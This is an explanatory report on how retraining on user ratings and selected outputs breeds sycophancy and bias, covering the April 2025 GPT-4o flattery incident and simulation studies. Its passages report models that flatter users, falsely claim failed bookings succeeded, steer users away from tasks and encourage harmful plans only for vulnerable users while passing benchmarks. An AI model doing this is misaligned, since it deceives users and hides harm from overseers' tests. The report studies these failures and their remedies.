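Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total, having registered their analysis plans in advance. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a conflict where the Reddit forum had blamed the person in their position, then read an answer that either supported or criticised them. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in eight rounds of live chat with a sycophantic or a critical model. The table shows the effect of sycophancy in points on seven-point scales:

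| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, stated source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answers | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Sycophantic answers made people 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair a conflict. People still rated these answers about 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were about 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Making the tone warmer or more mechanical did not clearly change the effect on people's judgement, nor did telling them a human had written the answer.

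The preference is modest but large enough to influence training. Judging by the margin of error in the live-chat experiment, a randomly chosen sycophantic conversation would get a higher quality rating than a critical one roughly 59% of the time, which is about the margin between the first and tenth models in Arena's example ranking.

The experiments had no neutral group, because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from critical answers making people more willing to apologise. In the live chats, the model had only the participant's account of a real dispute, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The study also measured only intentions after a single conversation, among English speakers in the United States. But its finding about ratings doesn't depend on who was at fault. People gave higher ratings to answers that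 took their side, so a developer who trains on those ratings will reward the model for siding with users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. Willison (2025) highlighted one Reddit user's report that ChatGPT had called his idea of selling "shit on a stick" genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it.

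By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory, fresher data and an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own. Together they could still shift the model toward answers that win approval instead of doing the task, because when rewards are added together, the weight given to each can decide which answer scores highest.

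The offline tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none of them explicitly reported sycophancy. No test in the release process measured it. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' impressions against the good results, and it launched the update.

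The A/B test was a weak check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. The test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to please users would do well. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that even a perfectly run test of this kind could favour the more harmful version.

OpenAI's account is solid on what the company changed, what its tests found and why it launched, but less certain about what caused the sycophancy. OpenAI calls its view of the changes' combined effect an "early assessment" and says only that it "believes" they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also thinks the thumbs data probably amplified the shift. OpenAI doesn't describe the primary reward, give the weights or report an experiment that retrained the model without the thumbs reward. It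 had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so generally. The incident is therefore good evidence that a release process can miss sycophancy, but weaker evidence that thumbs ratings caused it.

OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems block a launch, add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, let some volunteers try models before launch and announce even subtle updates. In its first statement, the company blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That will help only if OpenAI measures satisfaction by something other than whether users come back, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were also more inclined to return to the sycophantic model.

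### What OpenAI has reported since

In August 2025, OpenAI said that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same month, reports that the company scored answers in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used those scores as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

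These are large improvements, and the A/B figures come from real traffic. But a sycophancy score is also a proxy. A model can learn to avoid what the grader marks as flattery while still agreeing too readily in other ways. The system card doesn't specify whether the test and training used different graders.

OpenAI also continued to learn from user behaviour. It trains GPT-5's router, which chooses the model that answers each request, on signals such as users switching models, as well as on preferences and measured correctness.

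OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), on the August update to ChatGPT, describes a safer use of complaints. OpenAI built a test set from conversations in which users had reported factual errors, and a grader with web access checked the new models' answers to the same prompts. Compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, the rate of factual errors was about 60% lower for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 30% lower for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. Users' complaints determined which questions were tested, but the grader judged the answers, so agreeing with a mistaken user wouldn't raise the score. The document includes tests for emotional reliance but has no separate section on sycophancy.

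A reward can also favor unwanted habits unrelated to flattery. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had started putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward meant to encourage it scored answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked. The personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so a Nerdy answer was about 78 times as likely as any other to mention goblins.

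The habit also spread to answers without that personality. OpenAI first looked into it in November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1, but didn't find the cause until after GPT-5.5 had begun training. If a habit this noticeable took months to trace, a slight tendency to agree with users could easily take longer.

GPT-4o itself stayed available long after the rollback. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to retire it in August 2025 but kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026, when it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy.

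### Repeated training on simulated ratings

OpenAI didn't isolate the effect of thumbs ratings, but Williams and colleagues did so in a simulation. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model with safety training, and repeated four steps:

1. The model talked to simulated users, played by another language model.
2. The simulator rated each answer from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
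4. Training made answers like the first group more likely and answers like the second less likely.

In one setting, users asked for help booking flights, hotels, restaurants or events, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. Within a few rounds, the model learned to claim it had made the booking. It also learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

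In another setting, users described harmful plans and gave high ratings to answers that supported those plans. The model trained on these ratings encouraged drinking, theft and violence. When a pharmacist with a gambling problem asked about selling medication from work, it called her plan clever and told her how to avoid being noticed.

Most real users wouldn't reward such answers, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a group in which only a few users were vulnerable. The model received a short profile of each user, describing some as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and others as independent. Even when 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving the others appropriate advice.

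Such a small group can matter because a model that can tell two groups apart gets the highest total rating by treating them differently. Selecting extreme ratings may add to the effect. Only 6.25% of conversations counted as thumbs-up, so if the vulnerable 2% of users gave the highest ratings, they could supply almost a third of the positive examples. Real products may have a similar problem, since the few users who leave ratings may not be typical.

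The model learned to identify vulnerable users even when the profiles didn't mention gullibility and the only difference was that vulnerable users liked red and the others blue. Without profiles, it had to identify them from the conversation and made more mistakes. In that test, 75% of its conversations with vulnerable users were harmful, as were 20% of those with other users.

Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change. The trained models often scored no worse than the original, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, the difference disappeared. Averaging over typical conversations does a poor job of detecting behaviour that appears only with a few people.

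One of the two main remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up as much as three quarters of the data. It did improve benchmark scores, which could make a developer wrongly think the problem had gone.

The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions worked best everywhere. In the booking setting, the judge stopped the model from learning to lie about bookings, but training still rewarded good ratings, and the model learned to discourage users from booking instead. The judge let many of these subtler conversations through, even though it had access to the failed tool calls and had been instructed that hiding them from users was deceptive.

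### How far the simulation applies

The simulation shows that this behaviour can develop, but it doesn't measure how often it does. In reality, booking tools usually work, and many people would value honest advice about their drinking. The same harmful behaviour appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but these are also small and old by current standards.

Simulated users may also be too easy to please. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared real conversations with simulated ones and found that simulated users were more sycophantic than the models they talked to, while real users were less so. Real users' sycophancy increased only slightly during the conversation, but that of simulated users jumped to a high level with their second message and kept rising.

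A simulation can also give a worse result than live use. In conversations with deliberately difficult simulated users, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages complied with OpenAI's self-harm policy, compared with 96.7% for its predecessor. OpenAI saw no such drop in its live experiments. The simulated users may have been unrealistic, or the failures may have been too rare for the live experiments to detect.

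The 2024 study provides some evidence from real people. RLHF raised evaluators' approval of answers to factual and programming questions much more than it raised the answers' correctness. This supports the general mechanism, but not the claim that training would single out vulnerable users.

A newer experiment removes the most artificial feature of the simulation, users who reward harm. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), a model learned continuously from simulated users who accepted refusals without objection and made only brief, encouraging comments on qualities such as clarity. The model could still become misaligned. If this also happens with real users, removing malicious or vulnerable raters from the data won't be enough to prevent it.

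A more promising remedy for the false bookings is to reward models for admitting that they couldn't finish a task. OpenAI did this when training GPT-5, using tasks it had made impossible, for instance by disabling a tool or making it return errors. In tests with broken browsing tools, GPT-5's reasoning model gave deceptive answers 11% of the time, compared with 61% for the earlier o3. On impossible coding tasks, the rates were 17% for GPT-5's reasoning model and 47% for o3.

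OpenAI didn't train these models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, so the results don't show what that training would do. But the method fixes a specific weakness of user ratings. The developer knows that any claim of success is false because it broke the tool itself, while a customer waiting for a refund can't know. The shop could do the same by switching off its refund tool in a test environment and rewarding the assistant only when it reports the failure.

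## How retraining on selected outputs amplifies bias

Bias amplification is the growth of a skew in a model's outputs from one round of retraining to the next. It can happen when a developer keeps retraining a model on its own outputs after users or programs have picked which ones to keep. Each selection skews the training data slightly, the new model reproduces the skew, and the next selection adds to it. The model can therefore drift from what its developer wants even without exploiting a flaw in its scoring.

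### Ten rounds of a slight preference

Suppose the shop's assistant writes half its answers in a chatty style and half in a formal one. Customers approve of 55% of the chatty answers and 45% of the formal ones, and the shop retrains the assistant on only the approved answers.

Out of 1,000 answers, customers keep 275 chatty ones and 225 formal ones, so 55% of the training set is chatty. If the retrained assistant reproduces that mix, the next training set is 60% chatty. Every round multiplies the odds of a chatty answer by the same number:

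new odds = old odds × 0.55/0.45 = old odds × 1.22

After ten rounds the odds are about 7.4 to 1, so 88% of the answers are chatty.

Over the same ten rounds, the share of answers that customers keep rises only from 50% to 53.8%. Even if every answer were chatty, it would reach only 55%. A developer watching that number would see slow, steady improvement and might not notice that the formal style had almost disappeared.

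The shop can limit the takeover by drawing part of each training set from the original half-and-half mix:

| Rounds | Kept answers only | One tenth original mix | Half original mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 54.5% | 52.5% |
| 5 | 73% | 67% | 55% |
| 10 | 88% | 75% | 55% |
| 20 | 98% | 78% | 55% |
| Long run | 100% | 79% | 55% |

The calculation would be the same if the favoured answers were correct, and in that case the shop would want them to take over.

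### What repeated selection maximises

Image generators already work in much this way. Midjourney shows a user four pictures, and the user picks one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures, which other developers can train on. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when a model trains on such choices again and again. The paper assumes that the user sees *K* outputs and picks one, with each output's probability of being picked proportional to e^*r*, where *r* is its reward. With two outputs, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

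They proved that the average of e^*r* rises every round by at least

(*K* − 1)/*K* × (variance of e^*r*) / (largest possible e^*r*).

Improvement depends on variety in the model's outputs, and retraining on selected outputs reduces that variety. The average reward rises towards its maximum while the variance in reward falls to zero, until the model produces only the highest-reward outputs it could produce at the start.

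A larger *K* speeds this up. When *K* is very large, the odds in the shop's example grow by the full factor of 1.22 a round. If customers choose between two answers, half the pairs in the first round contain the same style twice, so choosing between those answers doesn't change the mix. The chatty share then reaches 73% after ten rounds, compared with 88% when *K* is very large.

Ferbach and colleagues also found that, for very large *K*, *t* rounds of selection produce exactly the same model as using reinforcement learning from human feedback to maximise the reward, with a penalty of weight 1/*t* for moving away from the original model. The equivalent penalty therefore falls without anyone choosing to lower it, and after ten rounds it is a tenth of what it was after one.

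One set of experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes such as planes and dogs. In each round, a generator made 50,000 images and was retrained on 2,500 selected ones. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed a plane, the generator eventually made almost only planes. In a more realistic test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it had chosen. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class shares grew steadily more unequal, even though this reward seems like a neutral measure of quality. When real images made up two thirds of each training set, the shares stayed roughly even and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

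One style of output can take over even when users disagree about which is best. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) extended the analysis to people who have different tastes and choose inconsistently. Training only on selected outputs still converges, but a tiny change in the reward can completely change the end point. For example, the mix of two styles stays the same if users keep exactly half of each, but if they keep 50.1% of one and 49.9% of the other, the first eventually takes over, although reaching 88% of the mix takes about 500 rounds.

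Mixing in a fixed set of original data removes this instability. The proof guarantees stability when the original data makes up more than 1 − 1/*K* of each training set, which is half for a choice between two outputs and three quarters for four. That share is sufficient, but a much smaller one may also work, as the one-tenth column in the table suggests. Both analyses assume that tastes stay fixed, whereas *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets them drift towards whatever the model produces.

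ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins may be an example from a deployed product. OpenAI found that a reward had encouraged them, and that the data for fine-tuning GPT-5.5 also contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It describes a loop in which the model's rewarded outputs became examples for the next round of fine-tuning. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. But the habit had also spread beyond that personality during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI doesn't estimate how much of the later increase came from reusing outputs.

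### When models train on each other's outputs

A model that trains on public text or images learns partly from the outputs of other companies' models, whose users have their own preferences. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that in this setting, adding more human-selected data can make a model fit its own users' preferences less well.

Selecting for a quality can reduce it when the indirect effect of selection outweighs the direct one. Suppose one model writes captions for images, another draws images from captions, and each trains on the other's output. In each round, people select captions that are 1 point more vivid but 1 point less precise. Vague captions lead to dull images, so each point of lost precision later reduces vividness by 0.6 points. Half of any lost precision also carries over into the next round, so precision settles 2 points below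 where it started, with each round's loss made up of the new 1 point plus half of the previous 2. Vividness changes by 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.2 points, ending slightly below where it started even though people selected for it every round.

(The paper's own text-and-image example has a similar reversal, but with its numbers, repeated retraining would swing further and further from the balance point instead of settling there.)

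The paper's image experiment is better evidence. The researchers trained two generators on CIFAR-10 images, one for users who liked warm colours and one for users who liked cool ones. Each training set began as half real images and half selected synthetic ones, and the researchers then gave the warm generator 2,000 more selected images per round. The extra images raised its score with its own users when at most 30% of its synthetic images came from the cool generator, but lowered it when the share was larger.

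Some of the extra images reflected the opposite taste, which helps explain the result. Real companies' users probably disagree less sharply, but a developer collecting popular AI outputs from the web usually can't tell whose preferences selected them. The researchers also prove that the two models stabilize if both training sets contain enough real data. Under that condition, they prove that the models' fit with users' preferences differs from that of models trained only on real data by an amount at most proportional to the synthetic share.

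### When the system decides what gets recorded

In the examples so far, people see both kinds of output and choose between them, but some systems also control which cases produce any data. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives hiring and lending as examples. An employer learns how well a candidate works only after hiring her, and a bank learns whether an applicant repays only after making the loan. If the model wrongly rejects a group of people, no new data will correct the error.

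The mathematics is clearest in predictive policing, which uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled a department that divides patrols between two areas in proportion to each area's recorded crime, then adds whatever the officers find to the records.

Suppose the records show 600 crimes in area A and 400 in area B, but a patrol is equally likely to find a crime in either area, with a probability of 10%. One round of 1,000 patrols goes like this:

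| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Old records | 600 | 400 |
| Patrols sent | 600 | 400 |
| Crimes found | 60 | 40 |
| New records | 660 | 440 |

Area A still has 60% of the records. The new data seems to confirm the old belief only because officers looked there more often. Chance can move Area A's share up or down in the early rounds, but the share then settles at a level that depends on the starting records and luck, not on the true rates.

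If the rates differ even slightly, say 10% in A and 11% in B, B provably gets all the patrols in the very long run. If A and B started with the same number of records, B's would have to grow about a thousandfold before B got 65% of the patrols. The shift is much faster if the department discards old records. If it used only the latest round's records, the odds of a patrol going to B would grow by a factor of 1.1 each round, as the odds of a chatty answer grew by a factor of 1.22 at the shop, and B would have 72% of the patrols after ten rounds.

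Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding some of the new records. The more often patrols visit an area, the more of its records the department drops. In the example, it drops 60% of the 60 crimes found in A and 40% of the 40 found in B, which leaves 24 in each. The correction works because an area's expected number of remaining records is proportional to

its share of patrols × its crime rate × the other area's share of patrols.

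The product of the two shares is the same for both areas, so only the crime rates make a difference. Inverse-probability weighting, which the shop used for customers who rarely leave ratings, has the same effect without discarding data.

The researchers tested the correction in a simulation of Oakland, using the two areas with the most recorded drug crime and estimates of actual drug use from health surveys. By those estimates, the area with more drug use should have received 56.7% of the patrols. Its share settled near that level with the correction but rose to 100% without it. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but didn't remove it. The correction also stabilised PredPol, a commercial program, though its predictions remained noisy.

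The simulation assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they stop more people per patrol in one area, that area's recorded crime will still be too high after the correction. The method also requires officers to visit every area at least occasionally, because it can only reweight records that exist.

The shop has the same problem if its assistant stops offering, say, exchanges instead of refunds. Customers can't rate an offer they never see, so the ratings will never show that some customers would have preferred it. An occasional random offer would supply the missing data.

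### Growth without anyone selecting

Bias can also grow when nobody filters the outputs. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied models whose labels for new examples become part of the next training set. In each round, people label *m* new examples and the model labels *k*. This feedback occurs, for example, when users post an image-tagging program's tags online and its developer later collects them for training.

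Whether a model amplifies bias depends on how it handles uncertainty. Suppose two thirds of the health workers in a set of photographs are nurses and one third are doctors, with nothing to distinguish them visually. The most accurate policy is to label everyone a nurse, which turns a two-thirds majority into 100%. A model that labels a random two thirds as nurses makes more mistakes but preserves the mix. In the shop example, an assistant that always used its more likely style would go from 55% chatty to 100% after one round.

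The two researchers proved that the bias stays bounded if the model's labels are never more than *δ* further from balance than its training data:

total growth in bias ≤ (*m* + *k*)/*m* × *δ*

Suppose *δ* is 2 percentage points and the model supplies four fifths of the new labels. The next model inherits up to 1.6 of those points and adds 2 of its own. The one after that inherits up to four fifths of that total and adds another 2, and so on, but the total never exceeds 10 points. If people supplied half the labels, the limit would be 4 points. The bound also requires that *δ* doesn't grow with the dataset.

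Their experiments show how much the first model's error matters:

| Task | Bias measured | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying small images, half of them dogs | Share labelled "dog" | about 50% | up 0.3 to 0.8 points |
| Labelling who does what in photographs | Share labelled female, in activities where the data was 70% female | 90% | 95% to 97% |
| Continuing text, with random sampling | Quotation marks per text | 0.4 | 0.6 |
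| Continuing text, searching for the likeliest wording | Quotation marks per text | 2.5 | 5.7 |

The ranges in the first two rows come from training sets in which the model supplied either half or four fifths of the new labels. In the photographs, the first model was already 20 points more skewed than its data, so the bound exceeded 100% and was useless. At the same time, the share of male labels rose for activities that already had mostly male labels. The dog classifier, by contrast, became more accurate as its dataset grew, although its small bias increased.

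Searching for the most likely wording exceeded the theoretical bound, probably because its outputs weren't guaranteed to resemble the training data. But it doesn't always make text worse. The share of toxic outputs fell from 14.5% to 11.5% with this search and didn't change with sampling.

Taori and Hashimoto largely stopped the growth in quotation marks by training the text model five times as long, so that it nearly memorised its data and reproduced the data's patterns. This cut the final figure from 5.7 to 0.8 but made the model much worse at predicting new text. For a chatbot, sampling the answers and adding fresh human data seem much better options.

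### When the same process improves a model

*Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) found large gains from repeated training on selected outputs. The researchers gave Qwen3 4B, a small language model, 1,000 puzzles in each of three areas: stacking blocks, directing Mars rovers and pushing boxes through a warehouse (the game Sokoban). A program checked each plan, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the valid plans from every round so far, then repeated the process.

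After five generations, the model solved 196% more block puzzles, 401% more rover puzzles and 196% more Sokoban puzzles. It also found longer plans. Most of the original model's block plans had up to 20 steps, while many of the fifth generation's had up to 35.

Most of the improvement came from selection. On the block puzzles, training only on attempts that passed the checker raised the number solved from 52 to 154. Training on all attempts raised it only to 79, despite using 4,017 examples instead of 356.

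The gains may be smaller on new puzzles, because every generation was trained and tested on the same 1,000. Once the model solved a puzzle, even by luck, the solution could enter its training data. The researchers meant the checker to represent users who share only answers that work. No real users took part, however, and real users also share many answers that don't work.

Corrêa and colleagues also proved that this process is a form of reinforcement learning. A basic method called REINFORCE multiplies each output's effect on the weights by its reward, as in the training of Cursor Tab. If valid outputs earn 1 and invalid ones earn 0, only the valid ones affect the weights, so the method is the same as ordinary fine-tuning on those outputs, apart from the size of each step. Examples from earlier generations need reweighting, like any other off-policy data.

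The selection rule therefore acts as a reward even if nobody has written one down. When users decide which answers to copy, post or save, the developer may not know what that reward is. It could conflict with safety training, for example if people mostly share answers that the model should have refused to give. User selection has already influenced real training data. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on web text from after GPT-3's release, which included GPT-3 outputs that its users had chosen to share.

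### What decides between improvement and amplification

The planning model improved because the checker selected for almost exactly what the researchers wanted. It judged plans by whether they reached the goal, regardless of tone. When customers keep chatty answers, they select for a style that may have little to do with whether the answers are right.

Most selection falls between these cases. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain why it can help at first and do harm later. They analysed a simple statistical model that repeatedly generates data, has an imperfect checker filter it, and retrains on what passes. Filtering reduces random error, but in the long run the model's estimate moves to the centre of the checker's beliefs. If the true value is 100 and the checker's beliefs centre on 105, a model that starts at 120 will improve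 until it reaches about 105, but one that starts at 102 will get worse. A stricter checker changes how fast the estimate moves but not the value it ends up at.

In an experiment with handwritten digits, a generator that started with only 500 real images produced much clearer digits after 40 rounds of retraining on outputs selected by a checker, while a copy retrained without this filtering got much worse. The filtered generator improved so much because it started out weak relative to its checker. A strong model with a weak checker has much less to gain, and a shop's AI assistant may already give more accurate answers than some of the customers who rate it could.

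The selected examples also have to stay varied. Corrêa and colleagues kept at most one plan per puzzle, the shortest valid one, so that easy puzzles that every generation solved couldn't crowd out the hard ones. Allowing several plans per puzzle made the results worse. The shop could similarly limit the number of examples from each type of question and include a fixed set of answers written by its refund specialists.

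Neither measure makes up for a bad selection rule, so the shop should keep an answer for training only if it passes a check against the current return policy, however much the customer liked it. Someone also has to keep the policy page up to date, because if the checker uses last year's rules, each round of retraining will make the assistant more likely to repeat them.

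## How a deployed model changes its users and its evaluators

Checking answers against the return policy keeps false promises out of the shop's training data. But the shop still learns most of what it knows about the assistant's answers from customers, evaluators and automated judges, and all of them change over time, partly because of the assistant. Drift is any change in a model, its users or its evaluators that makes old measurements unreliable.

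### When a prediction changes what it predicts

A bank that expects an applicant to default charges her a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution, D. In their theory the distribution depends on the model's parameters, *θ*, and is written D(*θ*), because releasing a different model produces different data. They therefore evaluate a model by its error on the data that its own release produces.

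A model is at a *stable point* if it is already the best fit to the data it produces, so retraining returns the same model. It is at an *optimal point* if no other model, deployed in its place, would have a lower error on the resulting data.

These can differ even when the model is a single number. Suppose the shop offers exchanges instead of refunds and tells customers what percentage of people it expects to accept. If the notice gives 50%, 70% accept, and every extra point on the notice persuades another quarter of a point:

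share who accept = 70% + ¼ × (prediction − 50%)

The shop starts with a prediction of 50%, sees 70% of customers accept, and updates the notice to 70%. Then 75% accept, then 76.3%, and the numbers settle at 76.7%, the stable point, where the notice is true. But the prediction with the lowest average squared error is 90%. Only 80% of customers then accept, so the notice is 10 points too high, but their choices are more uniform and therefore easier to predict. The error is 0.170, compared with 0.179 at the stable point. This "optimal" prediction is an exaggeration, and the customers it pushes into exchanges may not be better off.

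Retraining settled here because customers reacted weakly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable point if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

Here *ε* measures how far the data move when the parameters change by one unit, *γ* is the loss's minimum upward curvature, and *β* limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. In the example *γ*/*β* is 1 and *ε* is ¼, so each round closes three quarters of the remaining gap. With stronger reactions, retraining may never settle. If customers avoid the phone line when the shop predicts a busy day and all ring when it predicts a quiet one, each retrained prediction is the opposite of the last.

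Settling isn't always good either, because the only stable point can be the worst one, as *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves. Suppose half of customers accept when the notice gives 50%, and each percentage point the notice moves from there shifts acceptance by 0.6 of a point in the same direction. A notice of 50% is then stable, but it leaves customers as unpredictable as a coin flip, and any other prediction would have a lower error.

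This theorem doesn't directly apply to a chatbot, because the loss of a large neural network doesn't curve upwards everywhere. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that convergence isn't guaranteed if any of the theorem's assumptions fails.

### What fresh human data can do

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, drops the requirement that the model's influence be weak and requires only that some part of the outcome not depend on the model. On a video site, for instance, 10% of what people click might reflect a video's quality and 90% its place on the page. Hardt proves that retraining can still end up ranking the videos by quality if the developer controls the size of the predictions, although the predicted numbers stay distorted.

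For language models, this steady part is fresh human text. Suppose each training set contains a fixed share of it, and the latest model wrote the rest, a share *λ*. Each round then multiplies the gap between the model's word probabilities and those of human text by *λ*. With 10% human text, *λ* is 0.9, so 35% of the original gap remains after ten rounds and 1% after 44.

Keeping all old data slows this down because the old outputs dilute the new human text. After *t* rounds, the gap is roughly proportional to *t*^(−*s*), where *s* is the human share of each round's additions. If *s* is 10%, the number of rounds must grow about a thousandfold to halve the gap.

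Hardt's calculation assumes that the model fits its data perfectly and that nobody selects among its outputs, so it doesn't rule out the amplification that selection causes. It also assumes that the human text stays the same, which may be wrong if the people writing it regularly read a chatbot's answers.

### Tastes that follow the model

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* studies a loop in which users pick their favourite outputs, the model trains on them, and users' tastes then shift slightly towards the new model's average output. Suppose the shop's customers have no preference between chatty and formal answers but come to like whatever they see more often. If the assistant starts with 55% chatty answers, customers begin to favour those, and the next version is chattier still. If it had started with 55% formal answers, the formal style would have won,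 so the winning style's popularity is poor evidence that it was better. The paper proves that without outside data, any distinct kind of output can take over permanently if it has a large enough head start in both the model and users' tastes.

In an experiment with an image generator and simulated users, planes rose from about 10% of the images to over 95% in 20 rounds when the users started out liking planes. Cats took over in the same way when the users started out liking cats. When real images from all ten classes made up 90% of each training set, the classes stayed roughly equal whichever of the two the users liked at the start.

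The test reveals little about changing tastes because the simulated tastes moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round. Strong fixed preferences would have produced much the same takeover. The proof that enough real data leads to a single end point is also very conservative. At the test's settings, it applies only if fewer than about one in ten billion training examples are synthetic, but the generator stayed balanced when one in ten were.

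Targeted real data can protect particular classes better than an even mix. The researchers wanted each of four classes to keep at least 8% of the output. When an even mix of real images made up half the training set, all four fell short. Real images chosen to protect those classes met the target with only a third of the training set, at about two thirds of the cost of an even mix large enough to work. A shop whose formal answers are disappearing should likewise add formal examples rather than a general sample of old answers.

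### People who learn a machine's bias

People pick up bias from a machine, at least for a while. In Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half the groups were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers classified the groups as sad 65% of the time.

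The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. When labels are noisy, guessing the majority label reduces errors, as in the example of the nurses and doctors. The network called every group sad when it was trained on random labels, 53% of which were "sad". It didn't exaggerate at all when it was trained on accurate labels with the same slight tilt toward "sad".

Another 50 people then practised alone, answering "sad" 49.9% of the time. In the next 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. By the last block, 61.4% of their first answers, given before they saw the network's, were "sad", so they had learned the bias and weren't just copying.

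Participants who saw other people's answers showed no clear change. Those answers were less biased than the network's, which explains part of the difference. Beliefs about the source also mattered, since participants who thought the network was a person ended at only 55.3%.

In a second experiment, people judged the direction of moving dots. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, while one that overstated the answer by 25 points raised their own estimates by about 2 points. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the measured influence was equal. In a third experiment, people looked at pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. Afterwards, they chose a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. A control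 group that saw abstract patterns showed no such rise.

So bias can pass from people to a model and from a model to people. But the study doesn't show bias growing over repeated rounds, because nobody retrained the network on the second group's answers. Glickman and Sharot also didn't test how long the effect lasts. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified tissue samples with a biased AI and then without it. The paper reports that warnings reduce the bias they acquire. The influence can also counter an existing prejudice. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, recommendations that challenged gender stereotypes reversed people's usual choices, and the result held up in a larger replication.

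### Did new GPT versions narrow what people wrote about?

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Qiu, He and colleagues looked in real use for the whole loop they fear, in which chatbots learn users' beliefs, repeat them back and so make everyone surer of them. In their mathematical model, each user treats the chatbot's opinion as independent evidence, even though it is partly based on the user's own. If *N* users give the chatbot's opinion a weight of *a*, and the chatbot gives each user's opinion a weight of *b*, the group becomes certain of something false when *N* × *a* × *b* is greater than 1. With 100 users, this happens when both weights are just above 0.1, though people may well give less weight to a source that pools millions of opinions.

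The researchers drew their evidence from WildChat, a dataset of about 838,000 conversations over a year. They arranged the concepts in users' messages in a tree and counted messages as more diverse when their concepts lay on distant branches. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion. The trend in diversity turned downwards on each of the three dates when the WildChat site switched to a newer GPT version.

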